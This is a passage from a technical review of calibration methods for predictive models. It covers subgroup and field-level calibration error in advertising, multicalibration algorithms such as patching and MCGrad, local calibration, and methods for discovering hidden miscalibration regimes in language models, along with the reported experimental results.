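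The tree splits where the outcome rate changes, which need not be where the model's calibration changes. If equal shares of two age groups earn over $50,000 but the model is overconfident about only one of them, that difference will not lead the tree to separate them. Splitting the held-out data also leaves fewer cases for each map. On the ten-class image data, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.0% with the tree and to 96.9% with a single Dirichlet map. Kelly and Smyth do not regard the loss of accuracy as significant, but it raises the error rate from 2.8% to 4.0%. A ten-class Dirichlet map has 110 parameters, and some ranges may have held as few as 200 images, so overfitting is a likely cause.

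The method also handles only one variable at a time. After calibration by age, the Adult Income model's VECE along education fell only from 9.95% to 8.53%. VECE did not rise along any variable, but Kelly and Smyth have no proof that this holds in general. They offer the tree as an illustration rather than a finished method.

### Fields in advertising

Advertising researchers had already developed a similar measure for categories such as website or advertiser, which they call fields. Advertising systems decide how much to bid by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the value of a click. If an advertiser values a click at $2 and the model predicts a click rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%, the estimated value of showing the ad is 20 cents, but the true value is 10 cents.

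*Field-aware Calibration* (Pan, Ao and colleagues, 2019) defines the field-level calibration error by taking the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed rate for each value of a field, then averaging these gaps, weighted by the number of cases. This is VECE with categories instead of ranges, applied to the probability of a click instead of the confidence in a chosen class. Because click rates are low, the paper also reports a relative version that divides each gap by the observed rate.

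They tested it on five datasets and compared score-only corrections with their own method, Neural Calibration. This method adds together two outputs, one from an increasing curve fitted to the model's score and one from a second neural network that takes all the input features.

| Data and field | No correction | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Neural Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Seguro insurance claims, anonymous field | 28.55% | 4.47% | 4.30% | 3.66% |
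| Lending Club loan defaults, US state | 49.2% | 13.8% | 23.9% | 12.0% |
| Criteo clicks, anonymous field | 7.46% | 6.09% | 6.12% | 4.59% |
| Tencent clicks, advertisement | 27.12% | 25.45% | 25.72% | 22.87% |
| Avazu clicks, website | 12.88% | 18.56% | 15.18% | 10.91% |

On the insurance data, a single calibration curve for all inputs removed most of the relative error, leaving 3.82%. Adding only the field to the curve made the result slightly worse, at 5.29%. On the Tencent data, no method helped much. Part of that error must be chance, since the field has about 100,000 values, one for each advertisement. If the roughly 20 million test impressions were spread evenly over the advertisements, random variation in clicks would produce a relative error of over 20%. Real traffic is concentrated on popular advertisements, so the actual error due to chance is lower.

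Avazu is the only dataset on which the score-only corrections increased the field-level error. The increase was almost invisible in the Brier score, which was 0.1215 before correction, 0.1216 after isotonic regression and 0.1215 after Platt scaling. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to changes over time, since they fitted the corrections on two days of data and tested them on later days. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) explains that a correction fitted on a short period has errors of its own, which can outweigh the benefit if the model had little consistent error to remove, or if its error in that period was in the opposite direction from its consistent error.

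A later test supports the explanation based on time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Field Model Calibration*, split the Avazu data differently and trained a different model. In their test, Platt scaling reduced the relative error across websites from 22.95% to 18.68%.

In their second dataset, from Huawei's advertising platform, a model predicted whether a click would lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, for 529 advertisers. Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.0022 to 0.0018 but raised the field-level error, measured as relative error across advertisers, from 36.57% to 39.29%. Choosing the correction by ECE would therefore have made the predictions worse for advertisers on average. The changes are small, however, and the failure was visible in another overall measure, which averages the gap over random subsets of the data and rose from 0.0008 to 0.0015.

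Correcting each advertiser separately is difficult when data are scarce. With 50 clicks in 500 impressions, the 95% interval for the click rate is 7.6% to 12.9%. Zhao and colleagues therefore move each group's predictions only part of the way towards its observed rate. To handle several fields, they calculate a correction factor for each and multiply the factors using fitted weights, which avoids dividing the data into every combination of fields. On the Huawei data, this reduced the relative error across advertisers to 27.28% and ECE to 0.0007.

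More recent work uses the same kind of check on live systems. In *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a single isotonic map fitted to pooled data from two regions cut ECE before the ad auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The signed errors had been −7.3 and −7.8 percentage points, so both regions needed nearly the same correction. *GateSID* (2026) grouped click predictions by item age and by how often users had seen the item, and found that the existing model underestimated the click rate in every group. When all the errors have the same sign, a single correction moves every group in the right direction, though it can overcorrect some.

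Other methods directly target differences between groups. When fitting the correction, *MCNet* (2025) adds a penalty that makes the ratio of predicted to observed outcomes vary less across the values of a field. The penalty also improved the overall ratio in most of the paper's tests.

Errors can cancel within a single field value, just as they can within an age band. If a model overestimates high click rates in one country and underestimates low ones, its mean prediction for that country may still be right. To catch such errors, *MLPlatt* (2026) sorts the cases in each country or device type into bins by score, computes ECE within each group, and averages the results weighted by group size. This leaves fewer cases in each bin, which matters because binned calibration error tends to be too high, as noted in *V-ECE* (2026), which despite its name presents a method for estimating ordinary calibration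 error. The grouped measure still misses errors that cancel among cases with the same country and similar scores, such as those of new and returning customers.

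## Calibration within many overlapping groups

New customers and customers in France are overlapping groups, because some customers belong to both. A correction fitted to one grouping can leave errors along another: when Kelly and Smyth calibrated their census model by age, its error along education hardly fell. Multicalibration covers all such groups together. It requires score-level calibration within every group in a chosen collection:

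P(Y = 1 | S = p, X in G) = p for every score p and every group G

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the requirement as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Since no trained model meets it exactly, they allow a tolerance α. Within each group, the score may differ from the true rate by at most α, except for a fraction α of the group's members. The groups can be any that a simple computation picks out from the data, such as all combinations of up to four attributes.

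Matching each group's mean is a much weaker requirement than calibration within each group. Suppose every borrower in some group has a 0.5 chance of repaying a loan, and a bank's model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The group's mean score is right even though every individual score is wrong. Calibration within the group rules this out but still allows a model to give everyone 0.5 when half the borrowers are certain to repay and half are certain to default. If the borrowers who are certain to repay are also a group in the collection, a multicalibrated model has to give them scores close to 1.

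Equal error rates across groups are a different goal from calibration within groups, and the two generally conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 probability of rain for each of ten days in city A and 0.2 for each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both. But anyone who carries an umbrella whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 is wrong on every dry day in A and on no dry day in B. Kleinberg and colleagues show in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups among both the positive cases and the negative cases, unless the groups have the same outcome rate or the model predicts perfectly. This happens because calibrated scores must average to each group's own outcome rate, so a group with a higher rate gets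 higher scores, including for members who turn out to be negative. Pleiss and colleagues published a related result in 2017.

Other comparisons between groups don't conflict with calibration. For example, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a model can be calibrated within each group and also rank cases equally well in each. An organisation that wants equal error rates can keep the calibrated scores and change its decision thresholds. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for several constraints of this kind, the best thresholds depend on only one adjustable number per group, even when the groups overlap.

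### Patching one group and score level at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that multicalibrates an existing model on held-out labelled cases:

1. Divide the scores into levels, such as ten bins of equal width.
2. For each group and score level, compare the mean score with the observed rate.
3. Where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift the scores of those cases by the gap.
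4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance, ignoring combinations with very few cases.

The algorithm has to keep an ordered list of its patches, because an analyst must apply them in that order to score a new case, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

For example, suppose the program that reads scanned words gives every word a score of 0.6, which is calibrated overall. A quarter of the words fall into each cell of this table of true rates:

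| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The collection contains four groups: printed, handwritten, short and long words. Handwritten words have an observed rate of 0.4, so the algorithm lowers their scores from 0.6 to 0.4. It then changes the printed words' scores to 0.8. Among the words now scored 0.4, the long ones have a rate of 0.3, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.3. The handwritten words still scored 0.4 are now miscalibrated again, because they are all short and have a rate of 0.5. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.5, and two more patches split the printed words into scores of 0.7 and 0.9. After six patches every score is right, although nobody listed long handwritten words as a group.

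A patch can therefore disturb a group that was correct before, but the process still ends because every patch lowers the Brier score by removing the calibration loss of the cases it moves. If a patch closes a gap of d for a share w of all cases, the Brier score falls by w·d². For example, if 10% of cases have a predicted score of 0.7 and an observed rate of 0.5, patching them lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Since the Brier score cannot drop below zero, the number of patches of any minimum size is limited.

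That limit can be high. With a tolerance of 0.1, ten score levels and groups that each hold at least 10% of the cases, the smallest combination the algorithm patches holds 0.1% of the cases. Each patch then lowers the Brier score by at least 0.00001, so a model that starts at 0.25 could need up to 25,000 patches. The reading program needed six patches, which lowered its Brier score by 0.05, its entire grouping loss.

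In theory, multicalibration reduces accuracy by almost nothing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model exists whose squared error is less than 6α above that of the best model in any chosen set. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the observed rates from limited data, so it may patch differences that are only noise. This risk is greater than in ordinary fitting because each patch changes the scores, which changes the sets of cases that the algorithm checks next. To let the algorithm safely reuse the same data, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much each estimate reveals about individual cases.

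### How often ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether patching helps on real data. They used five tabular datasets of about 10,000 to 200,000 cases (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits), two sets of texts (online comments and Amazon reviews) and two sets of images (celebrity faces and tissue slides). For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on bin edges.

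They compared ordinary training, standard corrections such as isotonic regression, the patching algorithm, and a newer family of multicalibration algorithms by Haghtalab and colleagues. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings. They took the held-out cases for post-processing from the training data, so a correction had to make up for the model having fewer cases to train on.

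Their results on the medical visits data show the general pattern:

| Model | Worst-group error: no correction | Isotonic regression | Patching | Accuracy before patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 86.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 86.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 85.0% |
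| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 85.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 71.4% |

Models that were well calibrated overall were also fairly well calibrated within groups, and patching made them slightly worse. Patching improved models that were poorly calibrated overall, but for naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement without any tuning.

Oddly, the results in the patching column are the same whichever model the algorithm started from, and so is the accuracy after patching, at 83.5%. This is probably because Hansen and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest worst-group error on validation data, and those settings used all the data for patching and none for training the model. About 83% of the people in this dataset have a negative outcome, so predicting a negative outcome for everyone would be almost as accurate. A nearly uninformative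 model can do well on worst-group calibration error, just as a constant forecast can do well on ECE.

Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression mostly gained 0.01 or less from multicalibration on the tabular datasets. The exception was the mortgage data, where they gained 0.03 to 0.05, but multicalibration also lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes almost always gained 0.05 or more.

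Patching helped more on images and text, where it reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments. Isotonic regression reduced it in four of the six. For a vision transformer on the tissue slides, patching lowered the error from 0.07 to 0.02. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on online comments, patching lowered it from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032. The image groups came from metadata that the models had not received, so some of patching's advantage on images may be due to the extra information.

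Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying a standard correction and checking the worst group before attempting multicalibration. Searching through the multicalibration algorithms' settings took one to two hours with 100,000 held-out cases, and many settings gave no improvement.

In theory, training alone can be enough. If a simple patch would lower a network's loss on a group, a sufficiently flexible network could have included that patch, and good training would tend to find it. Błasiok and colleagues have proved a version of this for large networks with ideal training. However, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) note in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the proof does not identify which groups a given network covers.

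### MCGrad: boosted trees that use the current score

The patching algorithm needs a list of groups, and its running time grows with the length of that list. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method from Meta that needs only a list of features. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Their method, MCGrad, works as follows:

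1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. Fit boosted trees whose inputs are the chosen features and the model's current score, and add their output to the current logit.
3. Multiply all the logits by one number, chosen to minimise log loss.
4. Repeat with the new score as an input, and stop when the log loss on the validation data no longer falls.
5. Refit on all the labelled data with the number of rounds that worked best.

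The score has to be among the inputs so that a tree can isolate, for instance, people under 30 with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The patching algorithm checks combinations of this kind. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that if the trees can correct a group only as a whole, boosting guarantees only that the group's mean is right. If the trees can also restrict a correction to a range of scores, boosting guarantees multicalibration, provided the analyst rounds the final scores into levels.

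Repetition matters because each round changes the scores, which creates new combinations to check. On four of the larger datasets, MCGrad used between 20 and 35 rounds. Limiting it to one round more than doubled multicalibration error on 6 of the 11 test datasets. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the error on the training data falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Its experiments also confirm that the method needs early stopping based on held-out data.

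Tax and colleagues measure multicalibration error with a statistic from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025). For each group, they find the range of scores where the total difference between scores and outcomes is largest, and divide that difference by the standard deviation expected from chance. The statistic is the largest of these values over all groups. It therefore measures the strength of the evidence against calibration, and rises with the amount of data even if the size of the error stays the same.

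The MCGrad benchmarks used logistic regression as the model to be corrected on 11 datasets, including the five tabular ones that Hansen and colleagues had used. Over a very large set of groups built from all the features, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression. MCGrad did not increase the error on any dataset, while isotonic regression increased it on three.

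The next table gives worst-group calibration error on six of the datasets, with the same measure and predefined groups as in Hansen and colleagues' study, to allow comparison.

| Task | Cases | No correction | Isotonic regression | Patching | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgage applications | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
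| Travel time to work | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

On the travel data, isotonic regression hid the failure almost completely. It cut ECE from 1.8% to 0.07%, while the worst group's error rose from 0.169 to 0.203. On the health insurance data, it cut ECE from 1.7% to 0.07% but left the worst group's error almost unchanged. On the employment data, however, a single curve removed more than half of the worst group's error.

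Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. But on the two smallest datasets in the table, no method helped much, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues. The large differences appear in datasets with over a million cases, more than Hansen and colleagues had in any tabular dataset. MCGrad's average log loss was 10.4% lower than that of the logistic regression it started from. Part of this gain probably comes from replacing a weak model with a stronger one, because boosted trees can represent interactions between features, most of which logistic regression cannot.

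Meta's live tests partly address this concern, because the models tested were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. Tax and colleagues added MCGrad to 27 of these models and compared the versions with and without it on live traffic. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, on the evaluation metric selected for each.

On a second platform at Meta, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and ECE for 86%. In a later round with 65 models, it improved log loss for 80.3%, but ECE rose by about 26% or more for the tenth of models with the worst results. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and attribute most of these declines to mistakes by the models' owners, such as using training and test data from different populations. Early stopping cannot prevent harm from such a mismatch, because the validation data come from the same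 population as the training data.

All the production figures come from Meta, and outsiders cannot check them. The figures cover only overall measures such as log loss and ECE, so they are evidence that MCGrad improves predictions in general but do not show how much it reduced errors within groups.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Multicalibration covers only the groups in the chosen collection. In the benchmark tests, the patching algorithm received a list of fewer than 15 groups per dataset. It reduced multicalibration error by 36% on average over those groups, but by only 1.4% over the much larger set of groups built from all the features. Tax and colleagues also report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered.

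A longer list of groups does not help if it omits the combination of features for which the scores are wrong. Suppose the reading program's true rate is 0.8 for short printed words and long handwritten words, and 0.4 for long printed words and short handwritten words. If all four kinds are equally common and have a score of 0.6, then printed, handwritten, short and long words each have an observed rate of 0.6. The patching algorithm finds no gap and stops, although every score is off by 0.2. Adding short handwritten words to the list would expose the error. MCGrad could miss it too. A decision tree can represent the pattern by splitting on both features, but boosting usually chooses splits one at a time, and neither split lowers the loss on its own here.

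Including every combination of attributes would remedy this, but it requires much more data. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3,360 groups defined by exactly four attributes, and with ten score levels there are 33,600 pairs of group and score level to check. If 10,000 held-out cases are spread evenly, each pair holds about 60 cases, and its observed rate has a standard error of up to 0.06. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, around 1,500 pairs would have observed rates more than two standard errors from the predicted rate by chance.

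In theory, however, adding groups increases the number of labelled cases needed much less than tightening the tolerance or allowing smaller groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound in which this number grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the cases needed. Halving the tolerance multiplies them by about 45, and allowing groups a quarter of the size multiplies them by 8. Later algorithms need fewer cases, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that even the best possible method needs about eight times as many when the tolerance halves. They also find that boosting with the score as a feature does not necessarily need less data than patching, because more expressive trees are harder to learn reliably.

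The benchmarks are consistent with this. MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 3%, 4% and 16% on the three datasets with fewer than 50,000 cases, and by 55% or more on the eight larger ones. The small reductions are hard to interpret because the error on those three datasets was already low, on a measure that depends on sample size. There may have been little error to correct, or too few cases to detect it. Where labels are the limiting factor, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from weak labels, which carry only partial information about the outcome.

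More data cannot help with a regime that the recorded features do not describe. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the extreme case of a bank that knows only whether each borrower belongs to a disadvantaged group. Its model can be multicalibrated on every group the bank can define and still give reliable and unreliable borrowers the same score. An analyst can look for new features, for example in a language model's written reasoning, or search for miscalibrated regimes without specifying them in advance.

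## Finding miscalibrated regimes that nobody has named

An early case of a regime without a label comes from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that checks for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and collapses a lung. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain.

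The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. AUC measures ranking rather than calibration, but an analyst checking calibration would also have lacked the labels needed to separate the two groups, because the dataset did not record drains.

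Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subset automatically. They clustered the positive cases by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint that drains mattered. On X-rays of bones and joints, the network did much better on images that show metal hardware than on others, but the same method failed to separate them. These images made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always match the metadata that developers have.

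### Averaging over similar cases

Miscalibration is harder to find than wrong answers because a single case cannot reveal it. If a model gives a case a score of 0.7, the residual (the outcome minus the score) is either +0.3 or −0.7, even when 0.7 is the correct probability. The standard deviation of this residual is 0.46, so an analyst has to average about 84 such cases to bring the standard error down to 0.05. The cases must also be similar, and the analyst has to decide what counts as similar. Errors in opposite directions cancel if the definition is too broad, and the average mostly reflects chance if it is too narrow.

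Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, fix the definition in advance. Their local calibration error (LCE) for a case x is

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, x_i) · (s_i − y_i) / Σ k(x, x_i) |

Both sums run over the labelled cases in the same score bin as x. For each case x_i, s_i is the model's confidence in its prediction and y_i is 1 if the prediction was correct. The weight k(x, x_i) = exp(−distance / γ) falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the features of x and x_i grows. For photographs, the features come from a separate image network, Inception-v3.

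The bandwidth γ controls the size of the neighbourhood. When γ is very large, every case in the bin counts equally and LCE becomes the bin's ordinary calibration error. When γ is very small, each case is effectively compared with itself, and the largest LCE approaches 1. Luo and colleagues choose a value in between. Their theoretical guarantee requires more labelled cases when neighbourhoods are small, about 16 times as many each time the smallest average weight that a neighbourhood receives is halved.

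They applied the measure to a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In the best-calibrated score bin, the overall error was 0.006, but the average LCE was 0.041. Some of this difference must be due to chance, because taking the absolute value turns random deviations in either direction into positive errors. They also mapped LCE across the feature space and found distinct clusters of error. These clusters are limited evidence of regional miscalibration, because averaging over neighbours also produces smooth patches from pure noise.

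Their correction provides more convincing evidence. It replaces each score with the weighted accuracy of nearby held-out cases in the same score bin. They tested it on a model that predicts hair colour from photographs of faces. They defined groups by hair type, which the correction had no access to, and measured the largest error in any score bin of any group.

| Correction | ECE | Worst-group error |
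|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.407 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.0% | 0.532 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.6% | 0.615 |
| Histogram binning | 2.5% | 0.218 |
| Local correction | 2.8% | 0.165 |

An analyst who looked only at ECE would have left the model uncorrected and ranked the local correction last. Across their four experiments, ECE had almost no positive correlation with worst-group error, while the largest LCE had correlations of 0.57 to 0.80. The isotonic regression result is somewhat suspect, however. On a dataset about neighbourhood crime rates, isotonic regression raised ECE from 15.1% to 30.6%, which suggests that they fitted it incorrectly.

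*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) extends local calibration to the full set of class probabilities, but warns that kernel averages can be noticeably biased when data are limited.

### Learning which inputs are similar

Features chosen in advance may group inputs by appearance or topic when the model's errors follow some other pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, therefore train a second network to place inputs with similar signed errors close together. The quantity they want to recover is the signed error as a function of the input,

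δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) − f(x)

where f(x) is the score. They estimate it by averaging the residuals of labelled training cases near x:

d(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) · (y_i − f(x_i)) / Σ K(x, x_i)

K(x, x_i) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the second network produces for input x, and σ is the bandwidth. Unlike LCE, this estimate keeps its sign, and the neighbours of x can have any score.

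Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train the second network to find useful neighbourhoods by making the average of d(x)² as large as possible. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.2 on half its inputs and underconfident by 0.2 on the other half. If every neighbourhood mixes the two halves equally, d(x) is zero everywhere, but if the representation separates them, d(x) is −0.2 or +0.2 and the average of its square is 0.04. This objective is closely related to the decomposition of the Brier score, in which the calibration loss plus the grouping loss equals the average of the true δ(x)².

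On its own, though, the objective rewards noise. The network could move every training case far away from all the others, so that each case's only neighbour is itself and d(x) equals its own residual. For a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7, the average squared residual is 0.21, five times the 0.04 from the real regimes in the example. To prevent this, they add a penalty for small neighbourhoods, and the network minimises

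loss = −mean[d(x_i)²] + λ · mean[max(0, m_min − m_i)²]

where m_i = Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) is the neighbourhood mass, a count of the cases around case i in which closer ones count for more. They set m_min to 20. A case with no neighbours has a mass of 1, from itself, and adds 19² = 361 times λ to the penalty before averaging. Because they train in batches of 1,024 cases but later average over as many as 20,000, a mass of 20 in training corresponds to about 390 in use. For a fixed representation, that would keep the standard error of d(x) below about 0.025. The guarantee does not cover a representation learned from the same residuals, so they have to check the results on other data.

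They choose the σ and λ that give the lowest Brier score on a validation set after adding d(x) to each score. The true δ(x) is the additive correction with the lowest expected squared error, so a better estimate of it should give a lower Brier score.

A synthetic test of the method used 10,000 points in three clusters, with known true errors. In one cluster the scores were right, and in the other two the true log-odds were 1 higher or 1 lower than the scores implied, so a score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of 0.73 or 0.27. The errors cancelled in the overall reliability diagram, which looked nearly perfect. Without the cluster labels, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true signed errors on test points.

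The method also recovered errors that varied smoothly, in waves, across the input space. It did worst when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. Choosing σ and λ by the Brier score usually worked almost as well as the best possible choice, with a median loss of 0.008 in correlation, but the loss reached 0.56 in the weakest setting. A simpler alternative, training a network to predict each residual directly, failed for closely spaced waves even when they were strong, probably because single residuals are too noisy a target.

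### Regimes in twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They ran each model on four datasets. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions on medicine. For these three, the score was the model's probability for its chosen answer. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses labelled with the one a person preferred, and the score was the model's probability that the person preferred the first.

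The second network's input was the model's final internal state after reading the question. Test cases with d(x) below −0.05 formed an overconfident region, and those with d(x) above +0.05 formed an underconfident one. The researchers computed a smoothed version of ECE for each region, then subtracted the value for the whole test set from the higher of the two. The difference is the extra miscalibration that an overall measure would miss.

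In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the gap was at least 0.06. The largest gap, about 0.13, was for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. The overall diagram showed only moderate miscalibration there, but the regions had much larger errors in opposite directions. Splitting the data by the dataset's own helpful and harmless categories did not reveal these errors.

It is less clear how much of the data these regions cover. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region held 41% of the test cases on average across the 18 combinations, but the sizes they list for the same combinations average about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. Even at the lower average, the failures affected far more than a few unusual questions.

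In 19 of the 48 combinations, the 95% interval for the gap included zero, so they showed no hidden regime. These included all three Gemma and all three Qwen models on MedMCQA. Some models were about equally overconfident on everything, which a single global correction can fix.

#### What the standard corrections did inside the regions

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both reduced calibration error over all the test cases taken together. Their effect was less consistent within the overconfident and underconfident regions, and they often made scores worse for inputs on which the model had been well calibrated. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where a single correction for English and Spanish messages made the English scores worse.

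Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also used their estimates to correct the scores. Simply adding d(x) can give an impossible probability, such as 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so they move the score only part of the way towards 0 or 1:

corrected score = f(x) + (1 − f(x)) · tanh(α · d(x)) if d(x) is positive, or f(x) − f(x) · tanh(α · |d(x)|) if it is negative

With α = 1, the score of 0.8 becomes 0.86. The value of α is chosen on the validation data. This correction reduced the error in both kinds of region without harming the well-calibrated cases, and its advantage over isotonic regression was largest where d(x) varied most between inputs. The comparison is good evidence that the score alone was not enough, but it does not show that this method beats other corrections that use the input, such as MCGrad, because the method was compared only with corrections based on the score.

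#### Could the regions be noise?

A method that searches for the worst region can find one by chance. To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in the training and validation data, repeated the entire search 20 times, and measured the gaps on test data with the original labels. They did this for six of the 48 combinations.

| Dataset | Model | Gap, real labels | Average gap, shuffled labels |
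|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real labels produced a larger gap than the shuffled ones in every case, so the method found more than noise. But for Qwen3-8B, shuffled labels produced a gap of 0.063, large enough to count among the 18 large ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute such results to random fluctuations. Shuffling may also produce a gap because the labels no longer depend on the score, which makes high scores look overconfident and low ones underconfident. The search would then separate inputs by score, and a model can really be worse calibrated at some scores than at others. Either way, a gap just above 0.06 is weak evidence of a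 hidden regime without this control. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran it on only six of the 48 combinations, chosen because earlier results had shown moderate or high variation, so most remain unchecked.

The regions were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points. Estimates from separate runs correlated at 0.81 to 0.98 and agreed on the direction of the error for 79% to 91% of test cases.

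They also tested whether the learned representation was necessary by averaging over neighbours in the language model's own internal state. This gave a positive gap in 58% of the combinations, compared with 80% for the learned representation, and mostly detected general overconfidence. At least for these models, similarity in internal state is therefore a poor predictor of similarity in errors.

The method does not explain why the model is miscalibrated in a region. On MMLU-Pro, the regions for Qwen3-8B mixed several subjects, so an engineer could not simply describe one as "law questions" and collect more of them. The method also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, which excludes open-ended answers, and the version Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested needs access to the model's internal state. They chose base models partly because those models' scores cover a wider range, but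 the results may not carry over to the assistants people use, since later training often changes calibration.

### Testing whether a miscalibrated regime exists

Mapping errors across the whole input space takes a lot of data. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, ask a narrower question: is there any subgroup in which the score differs from the true probability by more than a chosen tolerance? To test for scores that are too low, their procedure works as follows:

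1. Split the labelled cases into two parts. On one part, train several models to predict the residual from the input and the score.
2. For each of these models, sort the cases in the other part from the largest predicted residual to the smallest.
3. For each case, subtract the score plus the tolerance from the outcome, and multiply the result by the predicted residual.
4. Add these values up in order, stopping before the predicted residuals become negative, and record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
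5. Simulate new outcomes many times as if every true probability equalled the score plus the tolerance. Report a miscalibrated subgroup if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Suppose the true rate exceeds the score by 0.15 for 100 of 1,000 cases, the other scores are right and the tolerance is 0.05. If the sorting puts those 100 cases first, each raises the total on average, because its true rate is 0.10 above the limit (the score plus the tolerance). Later cases lower the total on average, because their true rates are 0.05 below the limit. The total therefore peaks near the hundredth case, and the peak's position indicates the size of the subgroup. Averaging over all 1,000 cases would make the subgroup's error harder to detect, and dividing them into bins might split the subgroup between two bins.

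Simulating the outcomes keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any sample size, even after the search over models and stopping points, because each simulation repeats that search. Feng and colleagues also give a version that uses cross-validation instead of a single split, but its 5% limit is approximate and requires large samples.

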